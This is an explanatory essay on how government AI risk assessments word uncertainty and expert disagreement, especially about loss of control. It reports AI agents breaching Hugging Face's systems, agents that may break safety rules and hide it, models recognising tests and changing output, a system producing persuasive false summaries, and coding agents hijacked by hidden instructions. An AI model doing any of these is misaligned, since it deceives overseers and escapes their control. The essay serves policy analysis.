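# Representing uncertainty and expert disagreement in AI risk assessments for governments

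## What AI risk assessments are and the terms they need

An AI risk assessment is a report in which a panel of experts reviews existing evidence on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it may cause, for people who have to make decisions about it. The panel judges how reliable published results are and states its conclusions and how sure it is of them, but does no new research. The format is older than AI policy, and its best-known user is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has written assessments for governments since 1990 and uses published scales to express likelihood and confidence.

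### The two international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and coding agents. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out between the full editions because the field moves too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The later one, the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

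Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. The full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society, industry, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report covers. All of these readers could comment, but the writers decided the final text. In climate assessments, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

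The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing body that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and need no UN approval for their findings. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A comprehensive report should follow in 2027.

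The two differ in scope. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers only "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the UN panel also covers benefits, human rights, education, culture and the environment, but excludes military uses. The two are not independent, however. Bengio leads both, two of the report's senior advisers (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) sit on the UN panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the report. A statement that appears in both may therefore not be independent confirmation.

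Both are for ministers, officials, regulators and diplomats, and for anyone else who has to form a view. Many of these readers cannot check the work themselves because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) points out, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on the panel to tell them how far to trust each finding.

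Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Scientists are meant to state what may happen and how sure they are, and governments to decide what risks to accept. These roles are hard to keep separate in practice. The UN panel comes close to making recommendations when it writes that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, are a change "that demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

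### The evidence dilemma

Both groups organise their work around a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but if it waits for conclusive data, the harm may already have happened.

In 2025, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They had not shown that the models would help, either, but they released the models with additional safeguards because of that possibility.

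Evidence can also overtake an assessment within months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The February judgement may still have been correct, since people stopped the incident. But it came with a warning that systems were improving in relevant areas and that tests might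 miss dangerous capabilities, and an official who ignored that warning would have been badly prepared.

Governments often cannot wait for conclusive evidence, so an assessment is useful largely for stating how probable something is and how good the grounds are for thinking so.

A little arithmetic makes the point. Say a safeguard costs 10 million and would prevent a loss of 200 million. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 10/200, or 5%. A finding that the loss "could happen" is true at 1% and at 40%, and gives no help. Now say the panel puts the chance at 8%. If that figure rests on thin evidence, and a study due in six months might move it to 1% or to 20%, there is a case for waiting, provided the harm is unlikely to come first. If the 8% is solid, waiting gains nothing. The official needs both pieces of information. (Averages are a poor guide where the loss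 would be permanent or ruinous, but the need for both pieces remains.)

### Likelihood, confidence, calibration and consensus

A *likelihood* is how probable someone judges an event or outcome to be. For example, a plumber might tell a household that its old boiler has a 70% chance of breaking down this winter, or use a word and say that a breakdown is "likely".

*Confidence* is how far a panel trusts its own finding, given the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. In the plumber's case, it is a judgement about the 70% estimate, and only indirectly about the boiler. Suppose the plumber has records of ten boilers of the same model and age, seven of which failed over a winter, while a colleague has records of 1,000, of which 700 failed. Both will answer 70%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93% for the plumber and from about 67% to 73% for the colleague.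 If each then sees ten more boilers survive the winter, the plumber's estimate falls to 35% and the colleague's to 69%. Low confidence means in practice that a modest amount of new evidence could change the answer a lot.

A claim can be likely with low confidence, like the 70% from ten records. It can also be unlikely with high confidence. If a maker has logged tens of thousands of winters for a newer model, and one boiler in a hundred failed, a breakdown is unlikely and the household has good reason to believe so. People can easily misread a claim that is unlikely with low confidence, because they may notice "unlikely" and overlook the low confidence.

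*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the plumber has given 200 boilers a 70% chance of failing, about 140 of them should have failed. A single boiler can't show whether the plumber is calibrated, because a 70% forecast allows for the boiler surviving. A calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. If half of all old boilers fail each winter, a plumber who tells every customer with an old boiler 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the customers can't tell whose boiler is more likely to fail.

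There is only a short record against which to check forecasts about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had predicted. That counts against those predictions, but we would need results from many such questions to show that the people who made them are poorly calibrated. Forecasts of a catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is no series of past cases.

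*Consensus* is general agreement among experts on a finding. If three plumbers each give the same 70% estimate about a boiler, they have a consensus. Their agreement justifies more confidence if each inspected the boiler separately, but it is little more evidence than one opinion if all three read the same bulletin from the manufacturer. Experts can also agree that nobody knows the answer. Consensus on a report is weaker than consensus on each sentence in it. The UN panel's members declare "a broad consensus" on their preliminary report and say that they do not expect any member to endorse every point.

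### Four things that "uncertain" can mean

Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. This could mean that nobody has measured it, that the measurements conflict, that experts interpret the same measurements differently, or that the outcome depends on events that no measurement could settle in advance. A government should respond differently in each case.

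Evidence is often missing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. For example, it finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed for an attack with biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It also warns that research on jobs comes mostly from rich countries, large firms and formal work, and may not apply in the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Some of the missing evidence exists but is held by companies, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Access to company data would fill those gaps, while the rest require new research.

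A gap in knowledge about a risk is not evidence that the risk is low, though people often treat it that way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI avoided this mistake in its September brief on the Hugging Face breach. Its members did not predict severe loss of control, but they also did not treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Evidence can also conflict. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment declines of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only one age group in exposed occupations, and the panel reports the Danish result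 without that limit, so both could be true of a single country. Bengio and colleagues describe such a pattern, with no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in fields such as writing. When results conflict, the first step is to check whether the studies measured the same thing.

Experts may disagree even when they have the same evidence. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI removes, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages significantly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an exercise that collected forecasts from economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of the disagreement persisted when all participants assumed the same speed of AI progress. They differed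 over how labour markets would absorb the technology, so better measurements of what AI can do would not reduce their disagreement much.

Finally, some uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself. Specialists call this aleatory uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. The UN panel reports that attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. Ten thousand more trials would measure that rate precisely but wouldn't show whether the next attack on a particular company will succeed. Further study does not help with that remaining uncertainty, but backups and spare capacity can help the company cope with it. Uncertainty in AI is rarely pure chance, though, because the rate itself changes as attackers adapt and developers patch their systems. Before attributing an outcome to chance,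 a panel should check whether further study could explain it.

A team writing an assessment has to make its choices in roughly this order. It works out what kind of disagreement it has, grades the evidence, chooses words to express likelihood, and collects expert judgements where studies are lacking. It decides how much space each view deserves and how to record members' dissent from a finding. Then it has to choose between scenarios and forecasts of the future, find a way to describe outcomes that are unlikely but very severe, and decide whether to publish a probability of catastrophe.

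## How AI assessment reports have worded uncertainty and disagreement

Loss of control is a good subject for comparing the reports because both groups write about it and experts disagree deeply about it. Governments received three passages on it between January 2025 and July 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorted experts into three groups. Some thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but worth taking seriously because the harm could be so great. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described two groups, people who find such scenarios implausible and people who find them likely enough to deserve attention given how bad they could be. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote, without describing any groups, that the risk of losing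 control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more agency, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate their instructions.

The table compares what the three reports offer on loss of control.

| | Bengio and colleagues, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
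| Likelihood wording | "implausible", "likely to occur", "modest-likelihood" | "implausible", "sufficiently likely" to merit attention | "grows significantly" |
| Scale that defines those words | None in the section | None in the section | None in the report |
| Size of the expert groups | "some", "some", "some" | "some", "others" | No groups |
| Works cited for each view | None where the groups appear | Yes | No opposing view |
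| Reasons for the disagreement | Mixed evidence that is hard to extrapolate | Capabilities, propensities, deployment | None |
| Probability of loss of control | None | None | None |
| Evidence gaps on this risk | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Latest evidence | 5 December 2024 | Before December 2025 | Mid-2026 |

### What a minister could learn from each passage

The safeguard in the earlier example pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 5%. A minister can learn from the 2025 passage that some experts put the chance above 5% and others below. Those who say "implausible" are presumably below 5% and those who say "likely" are far above it, but "modest" could mean 2% or 20%. The minister also can't tell how many experts hold each view. If the experts in question were the edition's 96 contributors, the sentence would be true whether they split 92, 2 and 2 or 32, 32 and 32.

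It isn't clear that the contributors are the experts in question. They do write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. This frank statement at the front of a report to governments keeps readers from taking the text as unanimous. But the contributors don't list the questions or give the split on any of them, so outsiders can't tell whether loss of control was one of the major ones. In the milder wording of the 2026 edition, contributors "differ on some points" but share a belief in open scientific discussion.

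In their joint foreword to the 2025 report, ministers Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom noted that experts still disagree about where AI is heading and how far its effects will reach. They did not describe how expert opinion was divided. A foreword is a diplomatic text, so this is weak evidence of what they took from the report, but the report contained little more about the disagreement for them to pass on.

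One sentence in the 2025 section comes close to a forecast. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will gain the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that if progress is slower, such capabilities are "unlikely" in that time. This is more useful than the three groups because it gives officials something to watch, the pace of AI progress, but it still doesn't yield an estimate. "Cannot rule out" might mean 5% or 90%, and "unlikely" might mean 2% or 30%. If a minister puts the chance of extremely rapid progress at one in five, the overall chance of dangerous capabilities is somewhere between 2.6% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2%) and 42% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%). That range covers only the chance that the capabilities will exist, not the chance that any system will use them.

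The 2026 passage improves on the 2025 edition by letting an official look up who holds each position and why. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not, though these counts don't show how many experts hold each view. But the passage is worse in another way, because it merges the 2025 edition's second and third groups. Someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 70% can both find the risk "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, and that difference matters more to a minister deciding how much to spend than the difference between 3% and zero.

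A minister who had only the UN passage would not know that there was a dispute. "Grows significantly" gives a direction but no level, and could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%. "No scientific guarantees" is even less informative, because science guarantees very little. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio used similar wording at the launch, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. That is true whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two or one in a million. The phrase does make sense as a statement about the burden of proof. Regulators expect an aircraft maker to show that a plane is safe, and if no AI developer can do the equivalent, a government should know. But the panel would have to add what level of assurance is missing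 and what would provide it.

The omission is odd because the panel's mandate is to document "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". The panel also cites the 2026 edition, which sets out the opposing case that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Perhaps the panel's 40 members did not disagree about this, or they ran out of room in a preliminary report. The panel may also have been reporting the state of control methods, not the chance of disaster. None of these explanations would excuse leaving out a view that outside experts hold and that the reader will meet elsewhere.

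Word counts also support this. In the body of the UN report, counted by eye and excluding references, words beginning with "disagree" appear three times, twice in descriptions of the mandate and once in a footnote on economic forecasts. By the same count, they appear three times in the 2025 section on loss of control alone, and three times in the 2026 section. "Some experts" appears five times in the 2025 section and twice in the 2026 section, while "most experts" and "many experts" appear in neither. The UN panel does report a live dispute about elections, though not the one about loss of control. It uses "some experts" once, in a box on elections, where it writes that some see AI-enabled interference in recent cases and that others contest this.

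### The reasons behind the split

Knowing why experts disagree can be as useful as knowing how many are on each side, because it shows which research would reduce their disagreement. The two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* contain all of the reasons given for expert disagreement.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues considered separately whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. They gave evidence on both sides of the second question. In one experiment, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. More capable systems may find more such loopholes. But training on human feedback has sharply reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output, and researchers are building tools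 that help people give better feedback.

A theoretical argument also holds that a capable system with almost any wrong goal would have a reason to evade oversight, because most goals are harder to reach if an overseer can interfere. Some researchers have put this argument into mathematical form. The 2025 edition cautions that their results are limited because some of the main models assume that every way of generalising from training data is equally likely, which is false, and rely on the notion of a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose model.

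This is good material, and a patient official could learn a lot from it. But it doesn't link the arguments to the groups, so a reader can't tell whether those who find loss of control implausible reject the theory, trust the tools, or expect slow progress.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources: what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Deployment is new as a separate factor, and it covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

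A panel could use that breakdown to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of sufficient capabilities at 50% and the chance of a deployment that gives an opening at 80%, but one puts the chance that such a system would tend to act against human control at 2% and the other at 50%. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.8% for the first adviser and 20% for the second, on opposite sides of the minister's 5%. The whole gap comes from how they expect the system to behave, so the government should pay for research on that and can stop commissioning papers on how fast AI systems improve. If the gap came from deployment, the government could narrow it directly by restricting what AI systems are allowed to access. The 2026 edition has the three factors but doesn't indicate which one divides experts most, so its readers can't use it to choose between these responses.

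### "Current systems lack the capabilities"

The 2025 and 2026 editions state one point without hedging, that existing AI systems could not cause loss of control. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported "broad consensus" on this. The 2026 executive summary stated that "current systems lack the capabilities" to pose such risks, but did not mention a consensus.

The word "current" can mislead in a document that people will consult for a year. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, but an official who opened it in the autumn would naturally have taken "current" to mean the systems then on sale. The edition also reports that the length of task AI agents can handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the UN panel later cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. If that pace held, agents a year after the cut-off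 could handle tasks three to eight times as long as at the cut-off.

The verdict rested on specific findings, so readers can check whether they still hold. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models trying to copy themselves could not reliably get past the identity checks of cloud providers. Researchers had seen systems undermine oversight only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory, and the systems usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

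The first of two relevant developments in 2026 was in cybersecurity, which the 2025 edition had listed among the capabilities that could help a system escape control. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model and the initiatives around it showed how far this capability had advanced. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that advanced models found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks, including one that had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

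The second is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. Bengio stressed that this happened in "a real system, not a laboratory", so the sentence about laboratory settings is out of date. The broader verdict is harder to judge, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents rather than deploying them in the ordinary way, and people did halt the incident. In September, the UN panel took the view that halting it gave no assurance that humans can reliably keep agents under control today.

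Whether an incident like this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The panel's September brief requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. An official could read in one document that systems lack the capability for loss of control and in the other that humans may be unable to control them, and both statements could be right. A panel can avoid this confusion by printing its definition next to its conclusion and giving the date of the evidence in the same sentence.

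In other respects the September brief is more carefully worded than the July report. According to its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated what the incident shows from what might follow, and gave two readings of the event. The default reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind. The more serious reading is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Separating the two is useful to a minister because the first calls for better security and the second for different training. The release does not indicate how probable the panel thinks the more serious reading is. It also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is much stronger than the sentences around it.

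The first update between the two full editions had already given a reason for caution about any verdict on capabilities. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports the finding that AI models can recognise a test and change their output, which raises "significant questions" about whether testers can measure what a model can do.

The verdict on capabilities rests largely on tests, so the finding about tests should have changed its wording. If models sometimes hide what they can do, "lack the capabilities" should become something like "have not shown the capabilities in tests, which may miss them". The executive summary of the February 2026 edition states the verdict without qualification, then warns in the next sentence that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. But the verdict has no confidence level, and an official who copies one sentence into a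 briefing will copy the verdict without the warning.

### How fast AI will improve

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI advances over the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly found it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

The two statements cover every possibility except decline, so only a decline could prove them wrong. Without a probability for each path, nobody will be able to tell whether the judgement behind them was good. The list also doesn't help a minister decide whether a two-year consultation is too slow.

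The surrounding text is much more informative. The 2025 edition says experts disagree about whether "scaling", meaning the use of ever more computing power and data, will overcome the remaining weaknesses of AI systems. Some think it will, because larger models have regularly performed better and many early weaknesses disappeared as models grew. Others argue that these systems partly rely on memorised patterns and lack a real grasp of cause and effect, which no amount of scaling would fix. The edition gives firmer figures for computing power. The amount used for training had grown about fourfold a year, and could physically keep growing at that rate until about 2030, to some 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. A minister could therefore learn that a shortage of chips or electricity was unlikely to stop the trend soon, and that experts disagreed about how much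 the extra computing power would improve AI systems.

The 2026 edition added examples of what might slow progress (shortages of data or energy) and what might accelerate it (AI systems speeding up AI research). Its introduction says that "most experts" expect AI to continue improving, which indicates, though vaguely, how many hold that view. This edition also came with scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which make the possible paths more concrete.

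The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI again reports no division of opinion, but unlike the earlier reports it has measurements of recent progress. An index that combines roughly 40 benchmarks rose by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before. The length of software task that agents can complete had been doubling every 6.6 months, and came to double every 4.6 months. These figures show that progress had sped up, yet the panel writes only that improvement is "potentially accelerating". A few lines earlier it forecasts, without a hedge, that the field is moving towards, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Later in the same chapter, the panel describes short-, medium- and long-term stages that end in self-improving agents and exponential acceleration. The heading calls these "possible" trajectories, but the panel gives only one sequence,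 with no dates and no branch on which progress stalls.

### What the reports list as unknown

Listing evidence gaps is the most practical way to express uncertainty, because a government can act on them by funding a study or requiring a company to hand over data. Bengio's foreword to the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes highlighting such gaps among the changes since the May 2024 interim report, and both full editions list evidence gaps for loss of control.

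The 2025 list of needed research includes more studies of current capabilities and their trends, analysis of which capabilities loss of control would require, observations of misaligned behaviour in existing systems, work on whether alignment gets easier or harder as systems improve, and more realistic mathematical models. Bengio and colleagues add that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable, since companies have a financial interest in what they find about their own products. Although experts disagree about the danger, the same edition reports broad consensus among researchers on which questions need answers, such as how to measure progress and where to set risk thresholds.

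In their shorter 2026 list, Bengio and colleagues name the lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future capabilities and behaviour as a separate gap. In other words, the probabilities are missing because too few people have estimated them. Bengio and colleagues add that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and behaviour would scale up to loss of control.

The UN panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

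- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy
- effects on the labour market
- the use of AI by non-state actors to make chemical or biological weapons
- energy, water and other environmental costs
- the global supply chain behind AI
- whether governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and on society as a whole

Some of these entries are very clear. On productivity, the panel explains that forecasts differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. Others, like the one on supply chains, only call for further investigation.

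The panel's list of seven "example areas" omits loss of control. Because these are only examples, the panel isn't claiming that nothing is unknown about other areas, and elsewhere in the report it describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem. But a reader who checks the chapter on gaps to see where the science is weak will conclude that the panel is surer about loss of control than about water consumption, which few of its members can have meant.

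Wording is less of a problem when the evidence consists of measurements. The panel's November 2026 *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, published by the UN Innovation Network, states plainly in its summary that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages and that safety protections are easier to bypass in some of them. A government can check this for its own language with test questions written by native speakers.

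### The case for leaving out numbers, and the case against

The reports have good reasons to write "some experts consider it likely" without giving a number. They review published research, and there is no body of studies from which to derive a probability of loss of control. Any number would have to come from the contributors' own judgement, and collecting those judgements properly is a separate project. Vague wording also allows people who disagree to sign the same document. If the 96 contributors to the 2025 report had been required to agree on a figure, some would probably have left, and governments would have lost a text that people with very different views were willing to endorse. Newspapers will also repeat a figure such as "10%" without its definition, its time horizon or the doubts of those who produced it.

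Sometimes a government doesn't need a probability estimate. If the safeguard in the example cost 100,000 instead of 10 million, it would pay for itself at any probability above 0.05%. For a measure that cheap, such as a duty to report incidents, it is enough to know that serious people think the risk is real and nobody can rule it out.

Describing a risk without numbers causes problems when a measure is expensive and the decision depends on whether the chance of harm is 1% or 20%. A minister who isn't given a number will supply one, and two ministers reading the same sentence may supply very different ones without noticing. Wording without numbers isn't neutral either, since "no scientific guarantees" makes a reader more worried and "implausible" makes a reader less so. Nobody can check afterwards whether either phrase was justified.

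The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that an assessment can include numbers when somebody has collected them. For economic effects, unlike loss of control, it gives both a range of forecasts and a median from a large survey of experts. The forecasts range from a contribution to productivity of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The survey median is 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

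But the example also shows that a number with an unclear definition can mislead more than "some experts" does, because it looks precise. In the main text, the 1.2% is AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in the footnote it is total productivity growth, which would include growth unrelated to AI. If the main text is right, the experts expect AI to have a far larger effect than in the most cautious forecast, but if the footnote is right, they may expect hardly any.

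The case against numbers is strongest for a single probability of catastrophe, and it doesn't justify most of the omissions in these passages. A panel could supply a definition, a time horizon, the date of the evidence, the size of each group and each group's reason without false precision and without asking anyone for a probability. It could write, for instance, "On evidence published before December 2025, no AI system could have kept operating against a determined effort to stop it. We asked all contributors whether that will still be true in 2030. Of those who answered, *x* said yes, *y* said no and *z* said they could not judge. Most of those who said yes expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early, and most of those who said no doubt it." The panel would need to send its contributors a short questionnaire to get *x*, *y* and *z*, and would have to base the last sentence of the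 example on their answers.

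## Separating disagreements about facts, concepts and values

Counting the experts on each side is useful only if they are all answering the same question. Two people who give 1% and 40% for "loss of control" may be picturing different events, expecting different behaviour from AI systems, or trusting different kinds of argument, or one of them may just want governments to worry more.

A panel can identify the source of a disagreement by checking the possible sources in order. It first sets the definition and the time frame, then asks the question again. Next, it lists the factual questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. If members would still disagree after learning those answers, the panel looks for differences of method or of prior belief, meaning what each person thought probable before seeing the evidence. It records any remaining disagreement as a difference of values.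 Values come last because research can't settle them, and a panel that attributes a disagreement to values too early will stop looking for evidence that could have helped.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population or the economy tiny for at least a million years. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group and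 tried to summarise that person's views.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well by the end. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and began recruiting the concerned group through the project's funder, so the medians don't represent expert opinion in general.

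### Definitions and time frames

The size of the gap depended heavily on the question.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

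The last question defines the outcome more loosely and covers a longer period, so the table can't show which difference did more to narrow the gap. But the longer period clearly mattered, because the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. A panel would therefore report sharp disagreement or near consensus depending on whether it asked only about 2100 or only about the full thousand years.

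The term "human-level AI" causes the same problem. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates capability, deployment and societal transformation. This distinction is useful here because the groups nearly agreed about capability but disagreed widely about when transformation would happen.

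A panel assessing loss of control has to choose between an active and a passive meaning of the term. Bengio and colleagues cover the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control, and set aside the passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Two experts who agree on how likely each kind is may still appear to disagree if one calls loss of control likely, meaning the passive kind, and the other calls it implausible, meaning the active kind.

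### Breaking an estimate into parts

Suppose a panel has settled on active loss of control by 2040 as the outcome to estimate, and two experts' estimates still differ widely. The panel can split each estimate into the 2026 report's three factors, as in the example of the two advisers, but with each answer conditional on the ones before. The figures are again invented.

| | Expert A | Expert B | A divided by B |
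|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have sufficient capabilities | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| If so, some tend to use them against human control | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| If both, people deploy such a system where it has an opening | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| All three | 20% | 0.4% | 50 |

The fifty-fold gap comes entirely from a tenfold difference on propensity and a fivefold difference on deployment. The experts agree on capabilities, even though they may have spent years arguing in public about how fast AI will improve.

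The breakdown also shows how research could affect a decision. The minister's safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If new evidence on propensity lowered A's estimate to B's 0.05, A's total would fall to 2% and both experts' totals would be below 5%. If the evidence instead raised B's estimate to A's 0.5, B's total would rise only to 4%, and the experts would still give the minister opposite advice. Rules on what AI systems may access, by contrast, could lower A's last figure to 0.1 and A's total to 4% without changing what A believes about AI.

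The "if" in each row affects the estimate. If asked only whether people will deploy AI where it could do damage, B might say 0.9, since companies already do. B's 0.1 applies to systems that are both capable and inclined to resist control, and B expects testers to catch most of those, while A expects such systems to behave well in tests. If the panel multiplied B's unconditional 0.9 by the other two figures, it would report 3.6%, nine times what B believes. The product is the chance that all three conditions hold, which equals the chance of loss of control only if nothing else has to go wrong.

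Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did a similar exercise with real forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the study of economists and superforecasters that the UN panel cites. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy under each scenario. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The UN panel took from the study the result that economists disagree more about the effects of capable AI than about the pace of progress. This result rests on a breakdown of the variance in economists' forecasts. For GDP growth in 2030, 94.9% of the total variance lay within scenarios and only about 5% between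 them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports this as a finding that "the vast majority of expert disagreement is within scenarios". But the total variance also includes each forecaster's own uncertainty, which isn't disagreement. Most of the variance can lie within scenarios even when two economists agree about everything. Suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance, expect growth of 3.5% with it and 2% without it, and attach a standard deviation of 1.4 points to each forecast. The variance within scenarios is 1.4², or 1.96, and the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1.5², or 0.27, so 88% of the total lies within scenarios.

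The conclusion still looks right, because the economists' separate answers support it. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress anywhere between 17% and 60%, which is a wide spread. Yet their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario, 2.6% for the moderate and 3.3% for the rapid, so that spread shifts expected growth by only about 0.3 points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. That is a gap of 1.6 points between people who were all assuming the same AI. (They may not have pictured quite the same AI, of course. If "rapid" meant different things to different economists, some of this is a disagreement about definitions.)

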